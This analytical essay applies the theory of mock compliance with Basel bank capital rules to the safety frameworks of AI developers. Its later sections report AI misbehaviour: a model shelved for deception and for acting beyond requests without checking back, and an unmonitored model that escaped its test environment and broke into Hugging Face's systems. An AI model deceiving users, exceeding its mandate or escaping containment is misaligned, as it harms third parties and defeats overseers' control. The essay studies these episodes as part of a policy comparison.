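Basel I is the best evidence for the other side, because banks gamed it without models. A loan to a secure blue-chip company had the same risk weight as a retail customer's overdraft. Lall explains that a bank could therefore earn more on the same capital by replacing blue-chip loans with overdrafts. Banks also sold packages of loans to investors while guaranteeing the investors against losses. This lowered the banks' capital requirements but left them with the risk. Capital in the banking system rose sharply when Basel I took effect in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade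 these practices were reducing it again. A leverage ratio treats all assets alike, so it rewards riskier lending even more than Basel I did.

Goodhart's law also weakens Haldane and Madouros's case. The leverage ratio predicted failures in 2008 partly because many of the banks, particularly in Europe, had no leverage requirement and so no reason to manage the figure. If the leverage ratio became the main rule, banks would adapt to it too, and its past record would no longer be a reliable guide.

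The Basel Committee chose to use both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio, so that each makes the other harder to game. But before Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in 2023, supervisors would have had no more warning from the leverage ratio than from the risk-weighted one. Both banks reported leverage ratios of roughly 8% at the end of 2022 under their own countries' definitions, well above the Basel minimum of 3%.

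## Mock compliance with banking standards

Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse met the capital rules that applied to them. In East Asia after the 1997–98 financial crisis, banks also reported capital ratios far above the 8% minimum, but many had not written off their losses, and their supervisors allowed this.

In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, Walter (2004) tries to explain why a government would adopt a standard and then not enforce it. Officials in rich countries blamed the Asian crisis on weak financial supervision and promoted twelve international standards as the cure. These included standards for bank supervision, accounting and the publication of economic data. Most East Asian governments pledged to adopt international best practice, but they complied with some standards far better than others.

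### Four places where compliance can fail

A standard changes what a bank does only if a legislature, a government, a supervisory agency and the bank itself all do their part, and Walter names the type of failure that can occur at each.

| Who fails | Name of the failure | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Ratification failure | Parliament rejects a reform that the government promised to the IMF |
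| Government | Regulatory forbearance | Ministers let insolvent banks stay open or relax the rules on bad loans |
| Supervisory agency | Administrative failure | The agency lacks skilled staff, takes bribes, or avoids closing a bank because that would expose its own past mistakes |
| Banks | Private compliance failure | Banks ignore a rule because the courts do not enforce it |

When a parliament votes down a law, the failure is public, but the other failures are harder to detect and hard to tell apart. A government that wants weak enforcement can underfund its supervisor and then blame the supervisor's lack of capacity. If it has promised reforms in return for an IMF loan, it has a strong incentive to say that the failure was beyond its control.

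### Compliance costs and monitoring costs

Whether compliance is substantive or mock depends largely on what the standard costs the banks and companies that must follow it. Strict banking rules hurt a few powerful firms immediately, while the benefit, a more stable economy, comes later and is shared by everyone. Walter combines this compliance cost with the monitoring cost, the cost to outsiders, such as foreign investors or the IMF, of finding out whether compliance is substantive.

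| | Low compliance cost | High compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low monitoring cost** | The IMF's standards for publishing economic data | (no standard listed) |
| **High monitoring cost** | Other standards on openness in economic policy | Bank regulation, accounting, corporate governance, money laundering |

Where both costs are high, a government under foreign pressure can adopt the standard, take credit for it and enforce it loosely. Weak banks may support adoption if they expect lax enforcement. Walter therefore predicts that the gap between formal and substantive compliance will be widest in the bottom right-hand cell. He expects it to be wider still after a severe crisis, which increases both foreign pressure and the cost of complying.

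The hypothetical bank from the earlier sections shows why it is tempting to let a bank hide its losses. If a crisis ruins €3bn of its company loans and the bank writes them off, its capital ratio falls from 10% to about 3%, and the government must close the bank or find about €1.9bn to bring the ratio back to 8%. If the supervisor lets the bank keep the loans at full value, nobody has to pay yet.

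### The tests in East Asia

Walter first compared two standards at the end of 2003. The IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard requires a country to publish specified economic statistics on time, and the IMF states on a public website whether each country meets it. Compliance with international accounting standards is much harder to check, because an outsider has to compare long national rulebooks and then find out whether companies and auditors follow them.

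| Group of countries | Met the IMF's data standard | Had fully adopted international or US accounting standards |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets in a widely used bond index | 58% | 29% |
| 18 countries with major banking crises in the past decade | 78% | 6% |
| 10 major East Asian economies | 80% | 0% |

In East Asia, China and Taiwan did not meet the data standard, and Taiwan could not have met it because it is not a member of the IMF.

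The contrast supports the theory less than it seems to. The two standards differ in both costs, so comparing them can't show which cost matters. A costly standard that outsiders can easily check would help to separate the two, but the matrix contains none. The zero also measures formal adoption. Mock compliance with accounting standards would mean that countries adopted them and companies then ignored them, whereas these governments openly kept their own rules. Walter explains this by the fairly weak foreign pressure to adopt the accounting standards, a third condition that the matrix leaves out.

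Even the 80% figure partly reflects formal compliance. The IMF can see that a country has posted its statistics but can do little to check their quality. Thailand began posting data under the standard in September 1996, and its currency collapsed the following July.

Capital rules give a better test because formal adoption was almost universal. In a World Bank survey, 90% of countries said they had adopted the 8% minimum, more than for any other standard Walter discusses. He compared the average capital ratios that banks reported in early 2002 with the financial strength ratings that Moody's gave them in March 2003. These ratings run from A to E and exclude the chance of a government rescue.

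| | Average reported capital ratio | Moody's financial strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D– |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D– |
| Japan | 10.5% | D– |

Judged by their capital ratios, Indonesian banks were much safer than American ones, but Moody's gave the Indonesian banks its lowest grade. This mismatch is less general than Walter's discussion suggests. The ratios and the ratings put the other six countries in nearly the same order, with only Thailand and Malaysia reversed. The two sets of figures are also about a year apart, and a strength rating covers more than capital, so a bank with plenty of genuine capital could still be rated poorly if it made no profit. The table is a good reason to distrust the Indonesian ratio, but proving that supervisors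 tolerated inflated ratios requires evidence from the banks' accounts.

### One Thai bank under two sets of rules

Thai Danu Bank provides unusually direct evidence because Singapore's regulator required its owner, the Singaporean bank DBS, to report Thai Danu's finances under Singapore's rules for classifying loans. At the end of 2001, 5.8% of Thai Danu's loans were bad under Thai rules and 27.7% under Singapore's. The bank was technically insolvent under Singapore's rules, although its Thai accounts showed positive net assets. Walter reports very similar results for a second Singaporean-owned Thai bank.

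Much of the difference came from restructured loans, on which a bank gives a struggling borrower easier terms. In Thailand a bank could move a loan out of the worst categories as soon as the borrower signed a restructuring agreement, and count it as healthy after three months of payments, compared with six in the United States. In April 2000 the Thai authorities relaxed the rule further and let banks count some restructured loans as healthy at once. Many of these loans later went bad again.

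The rule for classifying loans as bad can determine whether a bank is solvent. Suppose a bank has 100bn baht of loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, and must set aside half the value of every bad loan. If 5.8% of the loans are classified as bad, it sets aside 2.9bn baht. Suppose it then has 8bn baht of capital and reports a capital ratio of 8%. If 27.7% of the loans are classified as bad instead, it must set aside 13.9bn baht, which is 11bn more, and its capital falls to minus 3bn.

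Thai banks could also reduce what they set aside for loan losses by counting the property that borrowers had pledged. The Bank of Thailand told them to value it at the likely price under "normal market conditions", with no allowance for selling costs. Conditions at the time were far from normal, and the legal process for seizing property worked badly. If a borrower defaults on a 10m baht loan and the valuer values the pledged building at 8m, the bank expects to lose 2m, but it loses 6m if the building sells for only 4m.

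### Capital that depended on future profits

In Japan, the problem was the definition of capital. A company can often use a loss to reduce its tax bill in later, profitable years, and accountants record this expected saving as a deferred tax asset. Japanese rules let banks count the savings expected over the next five years as capital. American rules allowed one year's worth, up to 10% of tier 1 capital. According to figures Walter cites from the rating agency Fitch, by 2003 deferred tax assets made up more than half of the tier 1 capital of Japan's major banks and all of it at two of the top seven.

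Deferred tax assets are of little use in a crisis. Suppose a bank has ¥100bn of tier 1 capital, of which ¥55bn is deferred tax assets, and pays tax at 40%. To realise the ¥55bn, it must first earn ¥137.5bn in taxable profits. If it makes further losses, the tax savings may never arrive, so this part of its capital disappears just when the bank needs it.

In March 2003 the auditors of Resona, a large Japanese bank, rejected the value it put on its deferred tax assets. Its capital ratio collapsed, and the government had to rescue it. Walter, again drawing on Fitch, thinks that applying the American limit would probably have forced Japan to recapitalise, nationalise or close most of its important banks. He calls forbearance in such cases understandable and perhaps the only workable policy, though it has drawbacks. South Korea let its banks expand quickly into credit cards to rebuild their profits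 after the crisis, and the lending boom led to many new bad debts.

### Why the number did not prevent it

Walter counts bank capital rules among the standards that are hard to monitor, even though they contain a number. Anyone can compare a reported capital ratio with 8%, but to check the ratio itself, an outsider needs to know which borrowers will repay, what their property would sell for and whether the bank will make a profit. A supervisor who wants to protect a weak bank can be generous on all three. An AI developer's test score would also be hard to check if nobody outside the company could rerun the test.

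A common number may even make mock compliance more attractive. Banks and governments know exactly what foreign investors want to see, and 90% of countries could say they had adopted it. They would have had less to cite under a standard that required only "adequate" capital.

The 8% minimum was still useful once someone independent examined the inputs. When Resona's auditors rejected one item, the bank fell below the minimum, so the government could not ignore what would otherwise have been an accounting dispute. DBS's shareholders could see how far apart the Thai and Singaporean figures were because both countries measured bad loans as a share of total loans.

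### What the IMF and the World Bank could reveal

The two institutions had the access to check the figures behind the ratios. They assess countries' financial systems through a joint programme begun around the time of the Asian crisis, and report separately on how well each country observes particular standards. But countries could decline an assessment or keep the result private. By the end of May 2003, 91 of the IMF's 184 members had completed 410 reports on individual standards and published 292 of them. Walter reports that China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had still published none in February 2004.

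A country's secrecy was not a reliable sign that it had problems to hide. Singapore's banks were among the strongest in the region, and the United States had published only one report, on its public finances. The published reports were also of limited use to investors. Analysts told the US General Accounting Office that they were "untimely, outdated, and too dense to be useful", and the authorities could remove information that might move markets.

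The assessors also had reasons to be tactful. If the IMF had announced that Indonesian banks needed a large injection of public money, depositors might have rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government could not yet afford a rescue. The announcement would also have damaged the IMF's relations with a member country. Walter concludes that the institutions responsible for exposing forbearance had an incentive to practise it themselves.

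### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Chey (2006), in *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, studied how Japan, Taiwan and South Korea applied the 1988 Basel Accord from 1988 to 2003. All three complied formally for most of that time. Chey distinguishes cosmetic compliance, another name for mock compliance, from comprehensive compliance, in which a country also meets the Accord's objectives. Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Taiwan achieved a high degree of comprehensive compliance only in the early 1990s, and South Korea only in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

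Pressure from foreign governments and markets helped bring about formal compliance but did not secure comprehensive compliance. Chey finds that comprehensive compliance required domestic enforcement, which worked only if the authorities could deal with banks that openly fell short, the regulator was independent enough, and the groups that stood to lose did not block it.

Walter's prediction about crises fits South Korea poorly. The country's banking system was among the worst hit in 1997, so the gap should have widened, but Chey sees it narrowing then. Taiwan's compliance began to slip in the mid-1990s, before the regional crisis. Both accounts could be right if a crisis can also remove the people who were blocking enforcement, or give the state a reason to pay for closing bad banks. But then a crisis could either raise or lower compliance, and Walter's prediction would lose much of its content.

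Walter and Chey also don't quite agree on the facts. Walter's *Governing finance* (2008) includes South Korea with Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand among the countries that showed "varying degrees" of mock compliance after the crisis, although the 2004 paper had already put South Korea's gap below those of the worst cases. In a later book, Chey describes the Korean change more cautiously, as a shift to "more effective" compliance. Moody's ratings do not settle the matter, since Korean and Japanese banks were both rated D–. When a supervisor makes banks admit their losses, those banks may, for a while, look just as weak as banks that are allowed to hide theirs.

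### Mock compliance in developing countries

Countries that had no part in writing banking standards still face pressure to look well regulated. Jones (2020) reports in *The Puzzle* that three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to adopt the latest standards. Of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, only India and Indonesia sit on the Basel Committee, which writes the standards.

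Many poorer countries don't adopt the newer standards. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *What are Basel standards and why do they matter?* divides Basel II and III into 22 components. Of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 19 had adopted none of them, 21 had adopted between 1 and 9, and 5 had adopted between 10 and 13. Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, call adoption outside the Basel Committee "shallow and highly selective". A country that openly stays with Basel I isn't feigning compliance, and it has a reason to feign compliance only if open refusal would hurt it.

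*Tussle for space* (Dafe and Engebretsen, 2023) examines Angola, Nigeria, Tanzania and Vietnam, and finds that three conditions together sustain mock compliance. First, the banking sector is oriented towards foreign markets, so refusing the standards outright would be expensive. Second, genuine enforcement would be politically damaging. Third, the state controls profitable markets, which presumably gives foreign banks and investors a reason to tolerate compliance they suspect isn't genuine.

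Angola seems to fit all three. Its banks mainly help move oil money abroad, and after 2009 they risked losing their links with foreign banks unless the country showed that it was regulating them. *Angola*, by Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen, describes how political insiders received bank licences and loans, often without collateral, and how this patronage helped keep the regime in power. In 2011 assessors found the country compliant or largely compliant with eight of the 25 Basel Core Principles for effective bank supervision. The authorities drafted 41 new regulations between 2014 and 2016 but enforced them very unevenly.

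Nigeria's regulators wanted Basel II and thought it suited the country's large international banks, but strict enforcement would have obliged them to intervene in several fragile domestic ones. Dafe reports in *Nigeria* that they slowed down, especially after oil prices fell in 2014. IMF and World Bank assessors had found Nigeria compliant or largely compliant with 14 of the 25 Core Principles in 2002 and with 18 in 2012. The higher score is weak evidence of better enforcement, because the country had a systemic banking crisis between the two assessments and Dafe still describes mock compliance as evident in its regulation.

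Vietnam's experience supports Walter's view of crises. Its central bank endorsed the Basel standards after 2006 and planned to comply with Basel II by 2010, but a banking crisis began in 2008. Enforcing the capital rules would then have meant finding public money for the state-owned banks or selling stakes in them to foreigners, which the leadership had long resisted. Tran-Thi and Vu-Thanh write in *Vietnam* that compliance was mock in those years and became more genuine after 2014, as the economy recovered.

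From 1991 until about 2008, under the influence of the IMF and the World Bank, Tanzania also promised more than it enforced. But its banks served the home market and had little need to impress foreign investors. Gray's *Tanzania* does not call this mock compliance and attributes the improvement after 2009 to a new central bank governor and plans for common banking rules in East Africa. A matrix of costs does not account for a change of leadership at one institution.

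Better enforcement would not necessarily have made all these countries safer. The Basel Committee wrote the later standards for large, complex international banks, and Jones doubts that they suit small banking systems with few supervisors. A regulator who adopts the standards to reassure foreigners but supervises local banks by simpler means is practicing mock compliance, though this may be a sensible use of a small staff.

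### Countries that exceed the standard

Even a government with sound banks may find that outsiders doubt its figures. Singapore and Hong Kong both set their minimum capital ratio at 12% instead of 8%, which Walter reads as a signal of serious intent. They were able to do this because the crisis had done less damage to their banks. He rejects wealth as an explanation because Japan was also rich, and regulatory independence because a deputy prime minister headed Singapore's regulator.

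Many countries set a minimum capital ratio above Basel's 8%. *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (Walter, 2014) found that 33% of 98 countries did so in 1999 and 42% of 123 countries in 2001. The share stayed at 40% or above until 2010. The 2001 increase probably came from countries that entered the data that year, since individual countries rarely changed their position. Almost no country reported a minimum below 8%.

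The stricter minimums were most common in poorer countries, which is a reason not to take them at face value. If supervisors let banks hide bad loans, a bank can report 12% almost as easily as 8%, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the bank is sound. Indonesian banks reported ratios of around 20% after the crisis, but Walter doubts that they were nearly that strong. A poor country can also have honest reasons for a high minimum. Its government may be unable to afford a bank rescue, or it may know that its supervisors miss some losses and want a margin for error. Mongolia seems to have set a high minimum for the second reason.

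China's formal compliance with Basel I rose quickly. By its regulator's figures, banks that met the minimum held 0.6% of the banking system's assets in 2003 and 99.9% at the end of 2008. The government had put new capital into the big state banks and taken bad loans off their books, so part of the improvement was real, but doubts about the remaining loans persisted. In 2011 China announced capital rules slightly stricter than Basel III, with an early deadline of 2013 for its largest banks, but it soon moved the deadline to the end of 2018.

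Rich countries can be strict about one ratio and lenient about another. After the financial crisis, Switzerland required its two biggest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, to hold total capital of 19% of risk-weighted assets, the highest figure among the major financial centres. It did not raise their leverage ratio above the Basel minimum, so the banks could meet part of the capital requirement by lowering their risk-weighted assets.

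### What would count against the theory

Mock compliance is difficult to study because comparing a country's rules with the Basel text can't reveal it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) bases its evidence of enforcement partly on interviews with more than 200 regulators, bankers and experts in 11 countries and regions. Such interviews can reveal motives that published figures would not, but two careful researchers can still reach different verdicts, as happened with South Korea.

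The theory can also become circular. If outsiders find no sign of cheating under a standard that is hard to monitor, a supporter can say the cheating is well hidden. Researchers can avoid this by estimating both costs before they look at compliance. Walter partly does this by using the severity of the crisis to explain why Singapore could comply and Indonesia could not.

Genuine compliance where both costs were high would count against the theory, and South Korea after 1997 comes close to that if Chey is right. So would widespread mock compliance with a standard that outsiders can easily check. The European Union's treatment of the Basel rules on derivatives fits the theory, because the EU departed from them openly in the text of its law and accepted a low grade from its peers.

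The evidence that compliance costs matter is fairly strong. In Thailand, Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam, the authorities held back when enforcement would have meant closing or rescuing banks. There is much less evidence on monitoring costs, because every country in these studies faced capital rules that were hard to check, and Dafe and Engebretsen's three conditions don't include the difficulty of checking. A better test would make checking easier for some banks and not for others. Singapore's disclosure rule inadvertently did this for Thai banks with Singaporean owners. If those banks then recognised their bad loans no sooner than other Thai banks, monitoring costs would matter less than Walter believes.

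## What AI developers have committed to and why it is hard to compare

Walter's theory predicts mock compliance where a standard is expensive to follow and hard to check. Applying it to AI first requires identifying what developers have promised and which promises an outsider could check.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. The central promise, according to the law firm Freshfields, is that a company must set out the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and must not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds.

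Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the commitments, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. So at least eight signatories had apparently not published one, ten months after the deadline. It is much harder to check whether the other companies have kept every risk below an intolerable level.

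Governments have since made some of these duties compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change the framework but must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories send their framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. All three use training compute as one criterion for which models they cover.

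### Sorting the duties

The table sorts the main duties by how an outsider could check them. Its last two rows cover companies' own documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the Californian and EU rules.

| | Checkable yes or no | Numerical | Rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company has published a framework with thresholds | Deadline of February 2025 | Which risks are "intolerable" |
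| EU Code of Practice | The company has signed | Deadlines for reports to the AI Office | Whether risks are "acceptable" |
| SB 53 | The company has published its framework and explained any changes | 30 days to publish a change, 15 days to report a serious incident | Whether safeguards are adequate |
| RAISE Act | The company has published its framework | 72 hours to report a serious incident | Whether safeguards are adequate |
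| Anthropic's policy | The company has published a Risk Report and disclosed any redactions | A report every 3–6 months, with the full version open to at least 200 employees | Whether there is a "strong argument" for safety |
| OpenAI's framework | The company has published it | Severe harm means more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage | Whether risks are at "acceptable levels", by "holistic judgment" |

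Nearly all the numbers in these commitments are deadlines or head counts. A bank could meet a duty of this kind by publishing its accounts on time, whatever its capital ratio. OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths or $1bn is more substantive, but it only defines a harm. The company says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability. One developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such an event and another only 1 in 100,000, and both could truthfully call the risk acceptable.

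### The same risk in two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. Reaching it triggers stronger safeguards against misuse.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
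| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| To do what | Create or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats |

These definitions are close, but a model could meet only one of them. A model that helps a chemistry graduate produce a known toxin, but not spread it, would seem to meet OpenAI's definition and not Anthropic's.

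The definitions diverge further at the next level. Anthropic's threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can do the work. OpenAI's top tier also includes novel weapons, but a model can reach it by completing every step of producing an already regulated biological agent without human help. Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is a world with the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI's lower tier assumes the tools of 2021, so help that counts as new under OpenAI's baseline may not count under Anthropic's.

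OpenAI has two scales, and it says the documents containing them may define catastrophic risk differently. The *Preparedness Framework*, its older voluntary policy, has High and Critical thresholds instead of numbered tiers. Under this policy, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. A bank can dispute a risk weight with its supervisor, but it can't make the final decision itself.

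### How Anthropic changed its own yardstick

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. It published five of the nine versions in 2026.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set more numerical requirements than the second. It called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic had tested and the point of danger. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that, in one domain, it had not designed them to establish the buffer, which its methods could not estimate with confidence. The second version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic says the short interval made it test often at the expense of testing well, which is plausible. But the numbers made the shortfalls easy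 to see, and Anthropic loosened them after falling short.

The larger change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic would have paused under this commitment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It says it would also strongly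 consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not deliver some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

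Anthropic says it could instead have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have been close to mock compliance with its own rule. Changing the rule in public is more like the EU writing its derivatives exemption into law. But its peers gave the EU a low grade for that, and no equivalent body grades Anthropic.

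A smaller revision in July 2026 shows how much can depend on a definition. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

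Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year, half the normal speed, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the speed compared with what would have happened, but the overall rate is unchanged, and the new version makes clear that this does not count. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is a poor sign of it. The reasoning is fair, but on either reading someone has to estimate how much of the progress AI caused, and the company holds the records needed to do that.

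### Restraint that outsiders cannot measure

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the model's high level of deception and its willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

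This looks like real restraint, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. But OpenAI also set the standard, and someone who knows only that the model "didn't quite meet" it can't tell how far short the model fell, whether the standard had changed since the previous release, or whether another developer would have released the same model. If a bank has a CET1 ratio of 13% and a requirement of 10%, a reader can at least see that it has a margin of three percentage points.

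*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already slowed its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

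*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. In the same announcement, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, began revising its framework as its models approached the upper end of the framework's scale. The timing makes it harder to compare Astra with later models, even though the old text may well have been out of date.

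Some of OpenAI's new safeguards come with figures. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a task needs and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined further measures. They include a way to stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Figures like these could become comparable if every developer published them under one definition. If a rival claimed 20 seconds today, a reader would need to know whether both companies measured from the same event.

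Outsiders can struggle to establish even simple facts about a developer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Safety reports and bank templates

Anthropic's Risk Reports have some features of a bank's Pillar 3 disclosures. They appear on a schedule and describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must explain notable changes in its safeguards since the last report and disclose each redaction, usually with a brief reason.

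A bank that leaves out a portfolio must still report its total risk-weighted assets, so a reader knows roughly how much is missing, but a notice of redaction doesn't show how much was removed. Anthropic's policy also lists the subjects a report must cover, such as evidence about a model's abilities and the safeguards in place, but doesn't require any figure to appear in the same form each time.

OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its summit commitments before the next summit, in Paris. In it, the company says it advances safety through "rigorous internal processes, external collaborations, transparent reporting", among other efforts. A bank with a capital ratio of 3% could describe itself in the same words as a bank with a ratio of 13%, because the description includes no measurements.

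The closest thing to a common reporting form is the OECD's questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Developers have been able to answer it since February 2025, and by that April the OECD had published answers from 20 organisations. Everyone gets the same questions, but the answers are mostly prose, and the OECD doesn't score them or check that they are true.

Outside checks on the companies' own policies are also limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that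 threshold.

### Attempts to score compliance

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments that developers first made to the White House in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

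A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. The study therefore measures disclosure more than conduct, and it recommends that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academic researchers, is designed to measure disclosure. It scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall.

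Raters agree fairly well on questions this concrete. In the first edition, in 2023, two researchers scored each developer separately and gave the same answer about 85% of the time. But disagreement on 15 of 100 items could move a total by as much as 15 points if the same rater gave the higher score every time. That could reverse the order of two developers with similar scores, but not of IBM and xAI, whose scores are more than 15 points apart.

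The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collects evidence, including safety test results and companies' survey answers, and a panel of experts grades each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades are informed opinions based mostly on public material. The Basel Committee's reviewers also use judgement, but they compare a country's rules with a text that all members have agreed on, and they can demand data from that country.

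### Does the mock-compliance prediction hold?

Walter's theory predicts that developers will publish frameworks, because doing so costs little and is easy to check. It also predicts that they will adopt a policy of holding back certain models but privately deviate from it, because holding back a profitable model is expensive and outsiders can rarely tell when a developer should have done so.

The public record described here does not show a developer claiming to meet a commitment that it knew it was breaking. Signatories that published no framework broke their promise openly. Anthropic itself disclosed its late tests and judged the risk to be minimal. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that escaped was a serious lapse, but the company admitted it and blamed a misjudgement.

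The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against the prediction, because OpenAI made a large sacrifice that it could perhaps have avoided without anyone noticing. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since customers don't want a model that deceives them, and Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. One such case is weak evidence about the industry. Companies are probably more willing to announce restraint than to announce that they ignored a worrying test, so they are likely to look more cautious in the public record than they are.

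Mock compliance also requires a standard that a firm can fail. A Thai bank's capital ratio was wrong if its borrowers were not going to repay, even if the bank believed they would. An AI developer writes its own framework, measures the risk and judges the result. If the framework permits any risk the developer finds acceptable, the developer complies as long as it is satisfied with its own reasoning.

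Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. That makes mock compliance a little riskier, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document. If the law binds only the legal documents, both companies can still revise their more ambitious policies freely. This is an inference from how they have arranged the documents, not evidence of bad faith.

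### The case for judgement

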